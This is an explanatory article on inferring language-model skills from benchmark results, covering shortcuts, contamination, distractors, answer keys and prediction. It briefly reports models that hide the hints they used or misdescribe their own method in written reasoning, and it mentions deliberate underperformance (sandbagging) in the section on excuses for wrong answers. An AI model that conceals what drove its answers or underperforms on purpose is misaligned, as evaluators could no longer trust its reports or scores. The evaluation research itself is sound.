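| Solver | Correct grids, % of puzzles | Intended rule, % | Unintended rule, % | Wrong rule, % | Unclassifiable, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
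| Humans (pictures) | 73 | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for humans. The human figure is uncertain because nearly a fifth of the human rules were missing or too unclear to classify. Leaving those out raises the human figure to 9%. If people had used an unintended or wrong rule in all of those cases, the figure would be 26%, about the same as for o3. That is unlikely, since people who give a vague answer or none may just be in a hurry, but the gap could still be much smaller than 20 points.

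The percentages also cover only correct grids, and o3 solved slightly more puzzles than people did. It gave both the right grid and the intended rule on 55% of all puzzles. People did so on 54% to 68%, depending on how the unclassifiable rules are counted. So o3 may have found the intended rule nearly as often as people did and also solved other puzzles by shortcut.

People could not have sorted colours by digit, because they never saw the digits. This might explain part of the difference, but when o3 was given images, 30% of its correct grids also came with unintended or wrong rules. Some shortcuts don't involve digits. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom one as the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box.

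With images, accuracy understated how often the models found the intended rule. o3 stated the rule on 40.0% of the puzzles but solved only 29.2%, and Gemini stated it on 23.5% but solved only 5.8%. The models often misread the size of the grid or the position of an object, then applied a good rule to what they had misread. With text, accuracy overstated how often o3 found the intended rule, since it solved 75.6% of the puzzles but stated the rule on only about 57%.

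Sorting the rules took judgement, and when four annotators independently classified 192 of them, any two agreed on about 85% on average. The team also ran each model three times on 48 of the text puzzles. The overall share of rules in each class hardly changed, but a model's rule fell into the same class all three times on only 54% to 56% of the puzzles. The results are therefore much better evidence of how often a model uses shortcuts than of what it will do on a given puzzle. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them, so the percentages are no guide to current systems.

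### A missing skill or a different one?

Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy on text puzzles overestimates humanlike abstract reasoning, though they do not call the unintended rules mistakes. They argue that models will need humanlike concepts to generalise well and to explain themselves to people.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warn against assuming that a model lacks competence whenever its method differs from the human one, a mistake they call "mechanistic chauvinism". They argue that a model that has learned a general procedure for addition can add, even if people use a different procedure, and that it might add better than they do. A model that looks up sums in a huge memorised table lacks this competence, because the table is useless for a sum that isn't in it. On this view, competence depends on how general and flexible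 a method is.

Millière and Rathkopf accept human reasoning as a starting point for studying models, because it gives researchers some idea of what to look for. Humans are the only undisputed example of reasoning in language, and models learn from human text. But Millière and Rathkopf think it is a mistake to define an ability by the way humans do it, because researchers need evidence to determine whether a model can have the same ability but work differently.

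Claude's rule about rare colours gets little credit by this standard, since it fails when the labels change. A rule that Gemini gave for an "inside and outside" puzzle is harder to judge. It deletes a coloured cell if the cell touches an empty area that extends to the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues present the rule as a stand-in for the concept of containment, but checking whether an area reaches the edge is a general way to tell the outside of a closed shape from the inside, and one that programmers use. As stated, Gemini's rule would miss an outside cell surrounded by other coloured cells, though a small change would fix that. Someone who wants to know whether a model can handle containment has more reason to give the rule credit than someone who wants to know whether the model thinks of containment as people do.

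Both sides accept that a skill has to work on new cases, so new items can settle much of the dispute. The two rules give different answers for the row 5 1 8, so that row would show which rule Claude was using. A further experiment would add the row and its answer to the demonstrations, which would rule out the shortcut, and then test Claude on another row. If Claude then finds the rule about the middle, it already had the skill but preferred another rule that fitted equally well. If it comes up with an even stranger rule, that is evidence that it lacks the skill.

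The second experiment matters because any finite set of demonstrations fits infinitely many rules. ARC's designers assume that the right rule is the simplest one in terms of concepts that people share. A solver that judges simplicity differently could lose marks without being any worse at reasoning.

Beger and colleagues ran a rough version of the first experiment on a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They gave it the public ARC puzzles with symbols such as "!" and "?" in place of the digits, so that it could no longer sort colours by number. On the original ARC, its average accuracy over two runs fell from 79% to 65%, so it kept about four-fifths of its success. On ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor, it fell from 23% to 15%. Beger and colleagues suggest that the model had adapted too closely to the usual digits. Some of the loss may instead have occurred because grids of punctuation marks are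 unusual text and might be harder for a model to read. Shuffling the digits among the colours would have avoided this problem.

### Recalling the answer

A model can also answer correctly by remembering the answer instead of using the skill. Contamination, the presence of test items in the training data, makes this possible, but a model that saw an item in training did not necessarily benefit from it. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes earlier experiments which found that a model can memorise an item without using that memory to answer it.

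The most direct way to check whether a model was trained on the test items is to search its training data for them. Outsiders can rarely do this because few developers publish their data. A search for matching text also misses paraphrases. According to *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026), fragments of solutions, online discussions of a problem and synthetic training data can also reveal an answer, even after a developer has deleted the item itself.

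Another way to check for memorisation is to hide one wrong option of a multiple-choice item and ask the model to supply it. A model can rarely work out the exact wording of a wrong option from the question, so one that reproduces it exactly has probably seen the item. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applied this check to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three reproduced options from three existing benchmarks, including part of MMLU-Pro, much more often than options from newly written items. This suggests that recent models have memorised some of the older items, but it doesn't show how many of their right answers come from memory.

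Comparing a model's scores on old and new questions can help show whether it answers correctly without the intended skill. *CoEval* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to memorise 200 public science questions. It then scored 100% on those questions, while GPT-4o-mini scored 84.5%. On 100 new questions, it scored 74% and GPT-4o-mini scored 81%.

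Memorisation explains only part of the 26-point drop. Before the special training, the small model scored 62.5% on the public questions and 53% on the fresh ones, so the fresh ones were probably harder. Subtracting that gap of about 10 points leaves about 16 for memorisation. The training also raised the score on fresh questions from 53% to 74%, so the model had learned something that carried over to new questions, even if it was only how to handle this format. With only 100 fresh questions, GPT-4o-mini's seven-point lead could easily be luck.

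### Fresh items of equal difficulty

New items work as a test of memory only if they are as hard as the old ones. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) checked this by comparing results on original and paraphrased items from four benchmarks. On HellaSwag, where models choose the most plausible ending for a text, models that had not seen the items in training scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases. Rewording the misleading endings had made the items harder for all models, so an analyst who took the drop as a sign of memorization would have wrongly concluded that every model was contaminated.

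Xiao and Cheng therefore subtracted the gap of a model they took to be clean:

contamination signal = (original − paraphrase) for the tested model − (original − paraphrase) for the clean model

One test of the measure used copies of Llama 2 that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Training on the test items produced an average signal of 18.7 points. Training on the benchmark's legitimate practice items produced −1.2 points, although this result comes from only two models. The measure missed copies trained on the paraphrases, which did better on the paraphrases than on the originals. Detecting these copies required a third set of items, newly written for the purpose.

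Ranking 47 public models by their scores on paraphrases instead of originals moved no model by more than three places, so contamination had little effect on their order. It is less clear how much contamination inflated their scores, because the formula for estimating inflation treats Llama 2 as uncontaminated, so any memorisation that Llama 2 shared with the other models cancels out.

Someone who only wants to choose the best model can tolerate inflation that affects all models equally. Claims about skills are more sensitive to it, because recalling an answer doesn't show the skill, even if every model does it. A skill profile can also be wrong if one category leaked more than the rest. The largest signal among the public models was 16 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K's mathematics problems, which would look like mathematical skill in a profile.

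Most of the 47 models are from 2023 and 2024, and contamination may have grown since. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reported that it had worsened sharply within a month and reached base models.

### Changed names and numbers

Test authors can also alter an item so that a remembered answer no longer helps but the reasoning stays the same. GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) popularized this approach by turning 100 GSM8K problems into templates and producing 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. The 25 models tested generally did worse on the new versions, and the researchers took this as a sign that the models did not really reason.

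*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the test with 20 of those models. Only 8 of them showed a statistically significant change once the analysis accounted for the 5,000 versions coming from just 100 templates.

The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, on average. A model can know which steps to take and still make mistakes when multiplying larger numbers. Controlling for number size made the change in performance statistically insignificant in half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the change was no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats, two of which asked for a short computer program instead of a worked solution.

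The other 12 models may also have been affected, because a test with 100 original problems would often miss a real drop of two or three points. Still, the original conclusion about reasoning was far too broad for the evidence, and all these models are now old. Similar tests on newer models include Pashby's kinship problems, where invented words made almost no difference for three of the four models once they could reason in writing.

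Altering a test item can introduce new difficulties. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute over why models did worse on letter puzzles when researchers shuffled the alphabet. One side attributed the drop to a lack of skill at analogies, and the other to the extra counting that a shuffled alphabet requires.

### An economics exam with misleading passages

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added irrelevant clauses to their problems, and some models' accuracy fell by as much as 65%. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) ran a similar test on 38 models, most of them from 2025 and 2026, using 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one correct answer. A second version of each problem adds a passage, typically about 37 words long, that looks relevant but does not affect the solution. For example, a problem about the best price for a monopolist to charge now might mention what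 the monopolist once paid for its factory.

Each version came with and without a request for an explanation, which made four forms. Every model answered each form five times, which produced 45,402 scored responses. A language model graded most of them against the correct answers, and another grader agreed with it on 97.6% of a sample.

The passages lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4, gained 0.2 points, while the most affected model lost 27.3. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points but did not reduce the drop caused by the passages.

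| Models | Clean problems, % right | With the passage, % right | Loss in points | Loss as a share of the clean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 that reason at length by default | 66.5 | 55.1 | 11.4 | 17% |
| 16 that can, but not by default | 54.9 | 42.1 | 12.8 | 23% |
| 5 that cannot | 44.3 | 30.4 | 13.9 | 31% |

Akimitsu concludes that reasoning "confers no protection", and the losses in points are too similar to tell the groups apart. But the losses differ more as shares of the clean score (last column), so the conclusion depends partly on the scale. The groups also contain different models, so a cleaner test would run the same model with its reasoning switched on and off.

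Akimitsu's view that the experiment separates recalling a familiar pattern from working out an answer seems too strong. A misleading paragraph can confuse a student who understands monopoly pricing, and a model that has memorised an answer might ignore the paragraph. The experiment had no human test-takers for comparison. It also had no version with a neutral passage of the same length, so it can't show how much of the loss came from misleading content and how much from extra text. Akimitsu has not published the problems, to prevent contamination, which makes it harder for others to judge whether the passages are as irrelevant as intended.

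The experiment shows that a correct answer to the clean problem is weaker evidence of skill than it seems. Users' real questions often contain irrelevant details, and picking out the relevant ones is part of what most people mean by economic reasoning. However, the models were still mostly as successful when the problems included the passages.

### What written reasoning can add

The correct grids alone would not have revealed the shortcuts in ConceptARC, which showed up in the rules the models stated. But a model can state one rule and use another, so Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule described the grid that came with it. When the tasks were given as text, the rule matched the grid in 98% of o3's answers and more than 92% of the other models' answers.

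A match between a model's stated rule and its answer is stronger evidence on some puzzles than on others. Gemini said it would delete the two smallest shapes and did so. The intended rule produces a different grid, so the stated rule is a good explanation of Gemini's answer. Claude returned the middle colour and described a rule about rare colours, but that rule and a rule of picking the middle colour both produce the same square, so the match gives no reason to think Claude used the rule it stated.

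*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which a model's written steps were not what led to its answer. In one experiment, researchers added a suggested answer to the question. Models usually adopted the suggested answer, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues also cite two researchers who caution that such tests can overstate the problem.

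Models sometimes make an error in a written solution and then correct it without comment. For example, a model may calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16 and then use the correct value, 13, in the next line. Anyone following the steps literally would get the wrong answer, so the model must have got the right one from something other than the written steps.

In a third case, researchers traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough, memorised estimate of the sum with more exact arithmetic. When they asked how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, as schools teach. That account was wrong, but the model can still add by Millière and Rathkopf's standard if its actual method works for new sums.

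Evaluators can test whether a model's written steps affect its answer by changing those steps. If the model gives the same answer after they replace a step with its opposite, that step probably didn't affect it. This test requires editing the text the model continues from, which users of commercial models often can't do.

Reading the model's reasoning is easier. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to label 15,282 written solutions by 15 small open models for faults such as invalid steps, shortcuts and reasoning constructed to fit an answer. On a set of competition mathematics problems, solutions with at least one fault still reached the right answer 40.8% of the time for models trained to reason at length and 17.8% of the time for ordinary models.

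Right answers therefore often follow faulty reasoning, but these rates are hard to interpret. One of the faults is a "lucky guess", defined as a right answer from wrong reasoning, so every lucky guess counts as a success despite a fault. In some of the other successes, the model may have corrected its own mistake, which is a sign of skill. GPT-4o also had the correct answer when it judged the reasoning, and may have judged solutions with right answers more leniently.

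A well-written explanation doesn't guarantee correct reasoning either. In the economics exam, the misleading passages reduced the share of explanations with correct reasoning from 57.9% to 45.9%, but the share in which the final answer followed from the reasoning hardly changed, from 85.9% to 84.6%. A reader who checked only whether the answer followed from the reasoning would have missed most of the decline in correct reasoning.

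A model's written work is stronger evidence when someone can check it without trusting the model's explanation of how it got its answer. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) used newly generated puzzles that ask whether a list of logical conditions can all be true together. A model that says "yes" too often can get a misleadingly high score, so the test also required every "yes" to come with a list of which statements are true and which are false. A program then checked whether that list met all the conditions. A correct list shows that the model solved that puzzle, whatever method it used.

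A rule like Claude's can be tested similarly, by treating it as a prediction. If Claude really sorts rare colours by their digits, it should answer 5 to the row 5 1 8 and keep making that kind of error on other rows where the two rules disagree. If it keeps returning the middle colour instead, the written rule described its behaviour poorly, and the original right answer deserves more credit than the rule suggested.

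## When does a model answer wrongly although it has the skill?

A wrong answer can mislead as much as a right one. Suppose an item shows a picture of some crates and asks what follows about them. A model has to read the picture correctly and then reason correctly about it. If the two steps are independent, the chance of getting both right is the product of their separate chances, as it was for the two planning abilities. A model that reasons correctly 90% of the time but reads only 30% of the pictures correctly scores 27%. A model that reasons correctly only 60% of the time but reads 80% of the pictures correctly scores 48%. Anyone who took these scores as measures of reasoning would rank the weaker reasoner higher.

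Reading the picture is an auxiliary demand, something the item requires besides the skill under test. If success at reading the picture and success at applying the skill are not independent, the first model's score could be anywhere from 20% to 30%. An evaluator can remove the demand by describing the crates in words, which should raise the score to about 90%. Similarly, when models were given ConceptARC's grids as images, they often found a good rule for a grid they had misread.

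A test's demands are different from its difficulty. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) gives the example of an arithmetic test. Larger numbers make the test harder, while turning the sums into word problems or pictures changes its demands.

### Small models and demanding formats

Developmental psychologists have long had to allow for such demands, because a young child may fail a task by misunderstanding the question or forgetting part of it. Hu and Frank asked whether these demands also lower the performance of weaker language models more than that of stronger ones. They gave 13 open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the same material in a more demanding and a less demanding form.

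In one comparison, the researchers either had the model write an answer, which is more demanding, or checked which of two answers it gave the higher probability. For example, if a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, the tempting price for the coat is $3 and the right one is $1.50. They did the same with number patterns. In a second comparison, they either asked the model which of two sentences was more grammatical or checked which sentence it gave the higher probability. They tested the prediction of a missing last word in a similar way.

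Models generally did better with the less demanding form, and the gap tended to be smaller for larger models. This trend was statistically significant for number patterns, grammar and word prediction, but not for the trick questions about prices. Across ten snapshots of one model during its training, the model also showed an ability earlier with the less demanding forms.

Part of the gap between writing an answer and choosing one would appear even without any hidden skill. A model that knows nothing about prices will pick $1.50 over $3 about half the time, but will almost never write $1.50. Weak models guess more, so their gaps would be larger too. The grammar test avoids this problem because guessing scores 50% in both forms. Its result is in the same direction, but barely significant (p = 0.046). A demanding test can therefore exaggerate the difference in skill between a small and a large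 model. All 13 models were base models without instruction tuning, so the size of these gaps is weak evidence about current systems.

### The same puzzle in seven languages

A newer test, *XLGoBench* (Jain, Jyothi and colleagues, 2026), found large effects of the same kind in models from 2025 and 2026. It sets five kinds of puzzle in English, Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Chinese, Tamil and Telugu. In one, the prompt lists the keys that lead from one room to another, and the model has to work out which room a sequence of keys leads to. A program builds the puzzles from a few sentence templates, which native speakers checked. People and rooms have codes such as A1234 instead of names, and the formatting instructions are always in English. The steps to the solution are the same in every language, so they alone can't explain why a model's accuracy drops from one language to another.

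The table gives results for Gemini 3 Flash, at the puzzle size where its English and Hindi results were furthest apart.

| Puzzle | English, % right | Hindi, % right |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms and keys | 85.6 | 32.1 |
| Ranking players from match results | 71.4 | 43.9 |
| Shortest chain of friends | 49.2 | 32.3 |
| Rooms and keys with random outcomes | 77.5 | 72.1 |
| A merchant's running balance | 52.6 | 49.1 |

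The last two gaps are small enough to be due to chance. The table also shows the worst case for each puzzle. The gap for rooms and keys averaged 23 points over all the sizes tested.

The models solved nearly all the small puzzles in every language and almost none of the largest, so a gap between languages appeared only on puzzles of intermediate size. A small difference in accuracy per step is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time in English and 99.7% in Hindi. It will then solve 99% of 10-step puzzles in English and 97% in Hindi. With 500 steps, the rates fall to 61% and 22%, and with 3,000 steps, to 5% and almost zero. A benchmark whose items are all equally difficult could easily miss the gap.

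Success on the small puzzles also shows that the model understood the Hindi instructions. As a further check, Jain and colleagues translated the templates from the worst-affected languages back into English, and accuracy did not differ significantly from accuracy with the original English templates. The puzzles have no lettered options, so position preferences, which vary between languages, can't be responsible either. The cause is still unknown, but most of the models reasoned in English whatever the language of the puzzle, so they may lose accuracy when switching between a long Hindi prompt and English notes. English is not always the easier language, since the Chinese model GLM-5.1 did 25 points better in Chinese on the chains of friends.

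Gemini's 32% in Hindi is therefore poor evidence that the model can't follow a long chain of steps. It is still the relevant figure for someone who will give the model long tasks in Hindi.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known argument about failures of this kind began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published a study of models that reason at length before answering. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size they could vary:

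- Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of n disks between three pegs and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves
- Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of n pieces swap places by sliding and jumping, which takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves
- River Crossing, in which n actors and their n agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own is present
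- Blocks World, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks

The models had to list every move, and a program checked the list, counting the whole answer as wrong if any move was illegal. On small puzzles, ordinary models did at least as well as reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but beyond a certain size the accuracy of both fell to nearly zero. Near that size, the reasoning models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models lack reasoning abilities that generalise beyond a certain complexity.

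Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, raised two main objections. The first was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so the models had lost marks on impossible items. The second was that long answers might not fit into the models' output. At about 10 tokens per move, the 64,000 tokens allowed are enough for Tower of Hanoi with 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not with 13. After correcting an earlier version, Lawsen acknowledged that most models had failed before nine disks, so the limit itself can't explain the collapse. He argued instead that models chose to stop early, and cited one that broke off "to avoid making this too long".

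Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi. They nearly always succeeded, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. This shows less than he suggests, because the puzzle is a standard programming exercise, and a model that knows or remembers the method may still be unable to carry out 255 moves without an error.

Shojaee and colleagues accepted the point about impossible items and removed them, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. They replied that models still mostly failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. On Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. This is a good answer to the objection about length, because stopping early would leave a model's list unfinished but wouldn't put wrong moves in it.

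"The Illusion of Thinking" reported that models did no better when the prompt contained an algorithm and they only had to carry it out. That description fits the Hanoi prompt, but the algorithm for Checkers Jumping was a general search that tries every legal move and backs out of dead ends. It doesn't specify which move is right, so the models still had to find the solution.

The early errors could be failures of reasoning or occasional slips. If slips were equally likely at every move, a first error around move 40 would suggest a rate of about 2.5% per move. At that rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, only 46% of the time, but it did so nearly every time. The error rate per move must therefore be higher in larger puzzles.

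Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation that doesn't involve a breakdown of reasoning. As a model works through a long string of similar symbols, small errors in how it picks out the relevant ones add up, and the answer goes wrong when the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, r for the amount of noise and q for the number of directions in which an answer can plausibly go wrong. If q is 2, it reduces to

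accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where c is the length of the task. With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. On a graph this looks like a collapse, although the model works in the same way throughout. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with three models on eight tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results well and failed completely in one case. A version in which errors add up more slowly fitted about as well, so the results support gradual accumulation more than they support this particular account of it.

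Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the objections directly in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable River Crossing puzzles. It reliably solved them with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, so the number of moves was clearly not the obstacle there. They also had the model solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long. It still failed consistently with about eight or more disks, which is strong evidence that answer length was not the main problem in that puzzle.

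In *LEAD*, the most informative follow-up, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) put the best strategy in the prompt and asked for one move per request, with no record of earlier moves. On Tower of Hanoi puzzles of up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini got no single move wrong in more than 8% of attempts. Asking several times and taking the most common answer removes most such errors.

In Checkers Jumping, however, most moves were almost free of errors, but in large puzzles o4-mini got a few of them wrong more than half the time, even when it was given the strategy and had nothing else to do. Voting can't correct an error that most of the votes share, so with 13 pieces of each colour, o4-mini never finished the puzzle by voting on single moves. Pushkin and Abbé then had it work out eight moves at a time whenever its answers for a move disagreed. This often exposed a mistake, and o4-mini finished the puzzle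 76% of the time. The difficult moves also varied from model to model, so they are not simply the hardest parts of the puzzle.

Each side was therefore partly right, but about different puzzles. The largest River Crossing failures came from faulty items. The Tower of Hanoi failures came largely from small errors that added up, while in Checkers Jumping a model failed on particular positions even when they were presented in isolation. Whether reasoning includes carrying out hundreds of steps without error depends on how it is defined.

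### Wrong answer keys

The impossible crossings are one example of items where good answers are marked wrong. Item-level results can help find such items. When an answer key is wrong, stronger models are more likely to give the true answer and lose the mark, so they often score lower on the item than weaker models do. The item then has negative discrimination, and its item characteristic curve slopes downward.

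Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turned this into a statistical test. For each item they fitted two curves for the chance of a correct answer, one forced towards 100% at high ability and the other towards 0%, and flagged the item if the second fitted better. They used the answers of 114 models to 19,164 items from seven benchmarks. Some of these benchmarks are ordinary multiple-choice tests, and in others the model picks the best of several replies to a user. They flagged 874 items, about 5%.

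Land and Bikel checked how often the flags were right by having GPT-5.4 judge the items after reading other models' arguments for and against the answer key. It judged the key wrong, or the choice of answer a matter of taste, for 81% of the flagged items and 3% of the rest. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding matters of taste, it judged 95% of the keys wrong.

These figures may be too favourable, because an item is flagged when strong models' answers differ from the key, and the judge is another strong model that may make the same mistakes. GPQA Diamond gives a rough idea of how often false alarms occur, since two independent experts had to reach the official answer to each of its questions. The flagging test still picked out 6 of its 165 items. On such items, weak models seem to answer at random while strong ones pick the same tempting wrong option, which produces the same downward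 slope as a wrong key. Someone who knows the subject is therefore needed to check a flag.

Land and Bikel found that a much simpler method, ranking items by how often the ten strongest models missed them, works nearly as well. Of the top 200 items in that ranking, 91.5% had wrong answer keys by the same standard. Both methods need a good range of models. With only seven, the share of wrong keys among the 100 most suspicious items fell from 98% to 71%. The curves can't be used for items that every model fails, so Land and Bikel read the 27 such items by hand.

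Faulty items are more common in some benchmarks than in others. The test flagged fewer than 1% of the items based on GSM8K, but 32% of those in the hard chat category of the RM-Bench benchmark. Each item in that category pairs a very short reply with a detailed one that contains a planted error, and the answer key always marks the short reply as better, although the detailed one is sometimes better despite its error.

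Suppose a quarter of the answer keys in such a two-way category are wrong. A model that judged every pair correctly would score 75%. Models that judged 95% and 75% of the pairs correctly would score 72.5% and 62.5%, so the wrong keys would halve the gap between them. In a category of 30 items, three wrong keys would lower a perfect model's score to 90%, which could look like a slight weakness compared with a category that has no wrong keys.

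Wrong answer keys distort the results of the best models most. If 4 of 100 keys are wrong and a model makes only 2 real mistakes, two-thirds of its recorded failures come from wrong keys. For a model with 40 real mistakes, wrong keys account for at most about a tenth of the failures. Anyone looking for a pattern in a leading model's failures should therefore first check that the keys for those items are right.

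A model's results are also suspect if it agrees with wrong keys unusually often. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model trained to score replies, matched 78% of the flagged keys on the tests of replies, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suggest that its developers may have trained it on data that overlaps with these benchmarks or tuned it too closely to them.

A model's wrong answers are stronger evidence about the model once the benchmark's own errors are fixed. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow and colleagues removed wrong answer keys and ambiguous questions from existing benchmarks, and found that leading models of the time still failed some simple items.

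### When is an excuse justified?

A model may also underperform deliberately, which evaluators call sandbagging. Because wrong answers can have so many causes other than a lack of skill, an analyst who believes a model has the skill could explain away every failure, and no failure would then count against that belief.

If an excuse for a wrong answer is right, the model should therefore succeed once someone removes the demand that supposedly caused the failure. For example, a model that failed because it misread a picture should succeed when the picture is described in words. If models failed River Crossing because the puzzles were impossible, they should succeed on solvable ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did solve most of those. But the same model failed the Tower of Hanoi even in short stages, where it should have succeeded if the length of the answer had been the problem.

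A change to a test item must remove the unrelated demand but still require the skill. If a model is asked for a program that solves the Hanoi puzzle, it no longer has to work out the moves, which the puzzle was meant to test. If it is offered two options, it can guess. Making the same change for a model known to lack the skill helps check for this problem. If that model's score rises as much as the first model's, the new version is simply easier.

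If removing a demand doesn't produce the predicted success, someone who thinks the model has the skill can always propose another demand that might be in the way. They may be right, but the new explanation needs its own test, and until it passes, the failure counts as evidence against the skill.

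## Does success on one set of items predict success on other tasks?

If model X has a skill at deduction, it should solve deduction problems that nobody has given it yet. Predicting new answers is a better test of the claim than explaining old ones, because an analyst who already knows the answers can nearly always find some set of skills that fits them. How much a correct prediction shows depends on how different the new problems are from the old ones. There are four main steps, and prediction usually gets harder with each:

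1. Other responses to the same items. The analyst hides some of the answers in a response matrix and predicts them from the rest. Other models' answers already show how hard each item is.
2. New items from the same test. The analyst has to judge their difficulty from the text, but they have the same authors and format as the old ones.
3. New tests of the same supposed skill. Other people wrote the items, often in a different format, so a shortcut that worked on the old test may fail.
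4. Real work. The instructions are usually incomplete, and there may be no single right answer.

Predictions can quickly get worse from one step to the next. SkillEval's AUC fell from 81.7% at the first step to 72.2% at the second, and to 46.9% on benchmarks that were not in its training data.

### Predicting 112 scores from 16 answers

Krumdick and colleagues used WILD, with its 65 models and 163 tasks, to try to predict results on new tests. They argue that a test of general abilities should be judged by how well it predicts results on tasks outside the test. They randomly split the models 20 times into 55 whose answers a statistical program could use in full and 10 that it treated as new. For each new model, the program used answers to a few items from some tasks to predict the model's scores on other tasks.

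The formula extends the two-parameter model:

P = σ( a(g + θ·k − b) )

As before, σ is the S-shaped function, a is the item's discrimination and b is its difficulty. The general ability g counts towards every item. θ lists the model's more specific abilities, and k lists how much the item depends on each. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives θ·k.

The program also chose which items to give. After each answer, it updated its estimate of the model's abilities and picked the item expected to make its predictions for the target tasks most precise. Its predictions for 112 held-out tasks missed the actual scores by an average of less than 7 percentage points after 16 answers and less than 6 points after 128. Several simple baselines and a statistical model that used only one ability were less accurate.

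This could save evaluators a lot of money. Running GPT-4o on one item about faulty tables costs about 60 times as much as running it on an MMLU question about world religions. When the program took cost into account, it reached an average error of 7 points with 22,000 tokens instead of 141,000.

The held-out tasks were only partly new, however. The 55 other models had already answered the items in them, so the program had data on how hard each item was. No such data exist for a test that has just come out. Krumdick and colleagues also split the data by task, and the 163 tasks come from only 27 benchmarks. A held-out task could therefore come from the same benchmark as a task that wasn't held out, with the same format and style of question. WILD's results fall somewhere between predicting success on new items and predicting success on new tests.

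A low average error can also hide large errors on a few tasks. If the predictions missed by 5 points on 109 tasks and by 30 points on the other three, the average error would be only 5.7 points. Those three tasks might be the only ones that require the skill someone cares about.

### What overall ability can predict by itself

Sixteen answers can't include even one item from each of 112 tasks, so they must mostly reflect the model's general level. That level is very informative because one component dominates the results in WILD. Krumdick and colleagues also trained the program to predict answers from general ability alone, as well as from all the abilities together, which made its estimates more stable when few answers were available.

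Scores on one test can predict scores on another yet provide very little evidence about a particular skill. Suppose that models differ only in one general ability, with loadings of 0.9 on an old deduction test, 0.9 on an arithmetic test and 0.85 on a new deduction test. The old deduction test and the arithmetic test will each correlate 0.9 × 0.85, or about 0.77, with the new deduction test. Because the arithmetic test predicts the new test just as well, the correlation between the two deduction tests doesn't show that skill at deduction in particular carries over to new tests.

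To support a claim about deduction, the old deduction test has to predict scores on the new one better than an arithmetic test of similar length and reliability does. The two deduction tests should also have different formats. If both were multiple-choice and the arithmetic test was not, the old deduction test could predict better just because models' preferences for certain answer letters affected both deduction scores.

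With 65 models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.65 to 0.85, so even a real advantage may be hard to detect. The difference between two correlations can be estimated somewhat more precisely when the same models took all the tests, but a deduction skill that raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.80 would still be easy to miss.

A skill profile has to predict results better than overall ability alone, so the relevant result for WILD is how much the extra abilities improved predictions compared with using a single one. The low average error mainly shows that a short test can replace a long one for estimating roughly how good a model is.

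### Predicting answers from the text of a question

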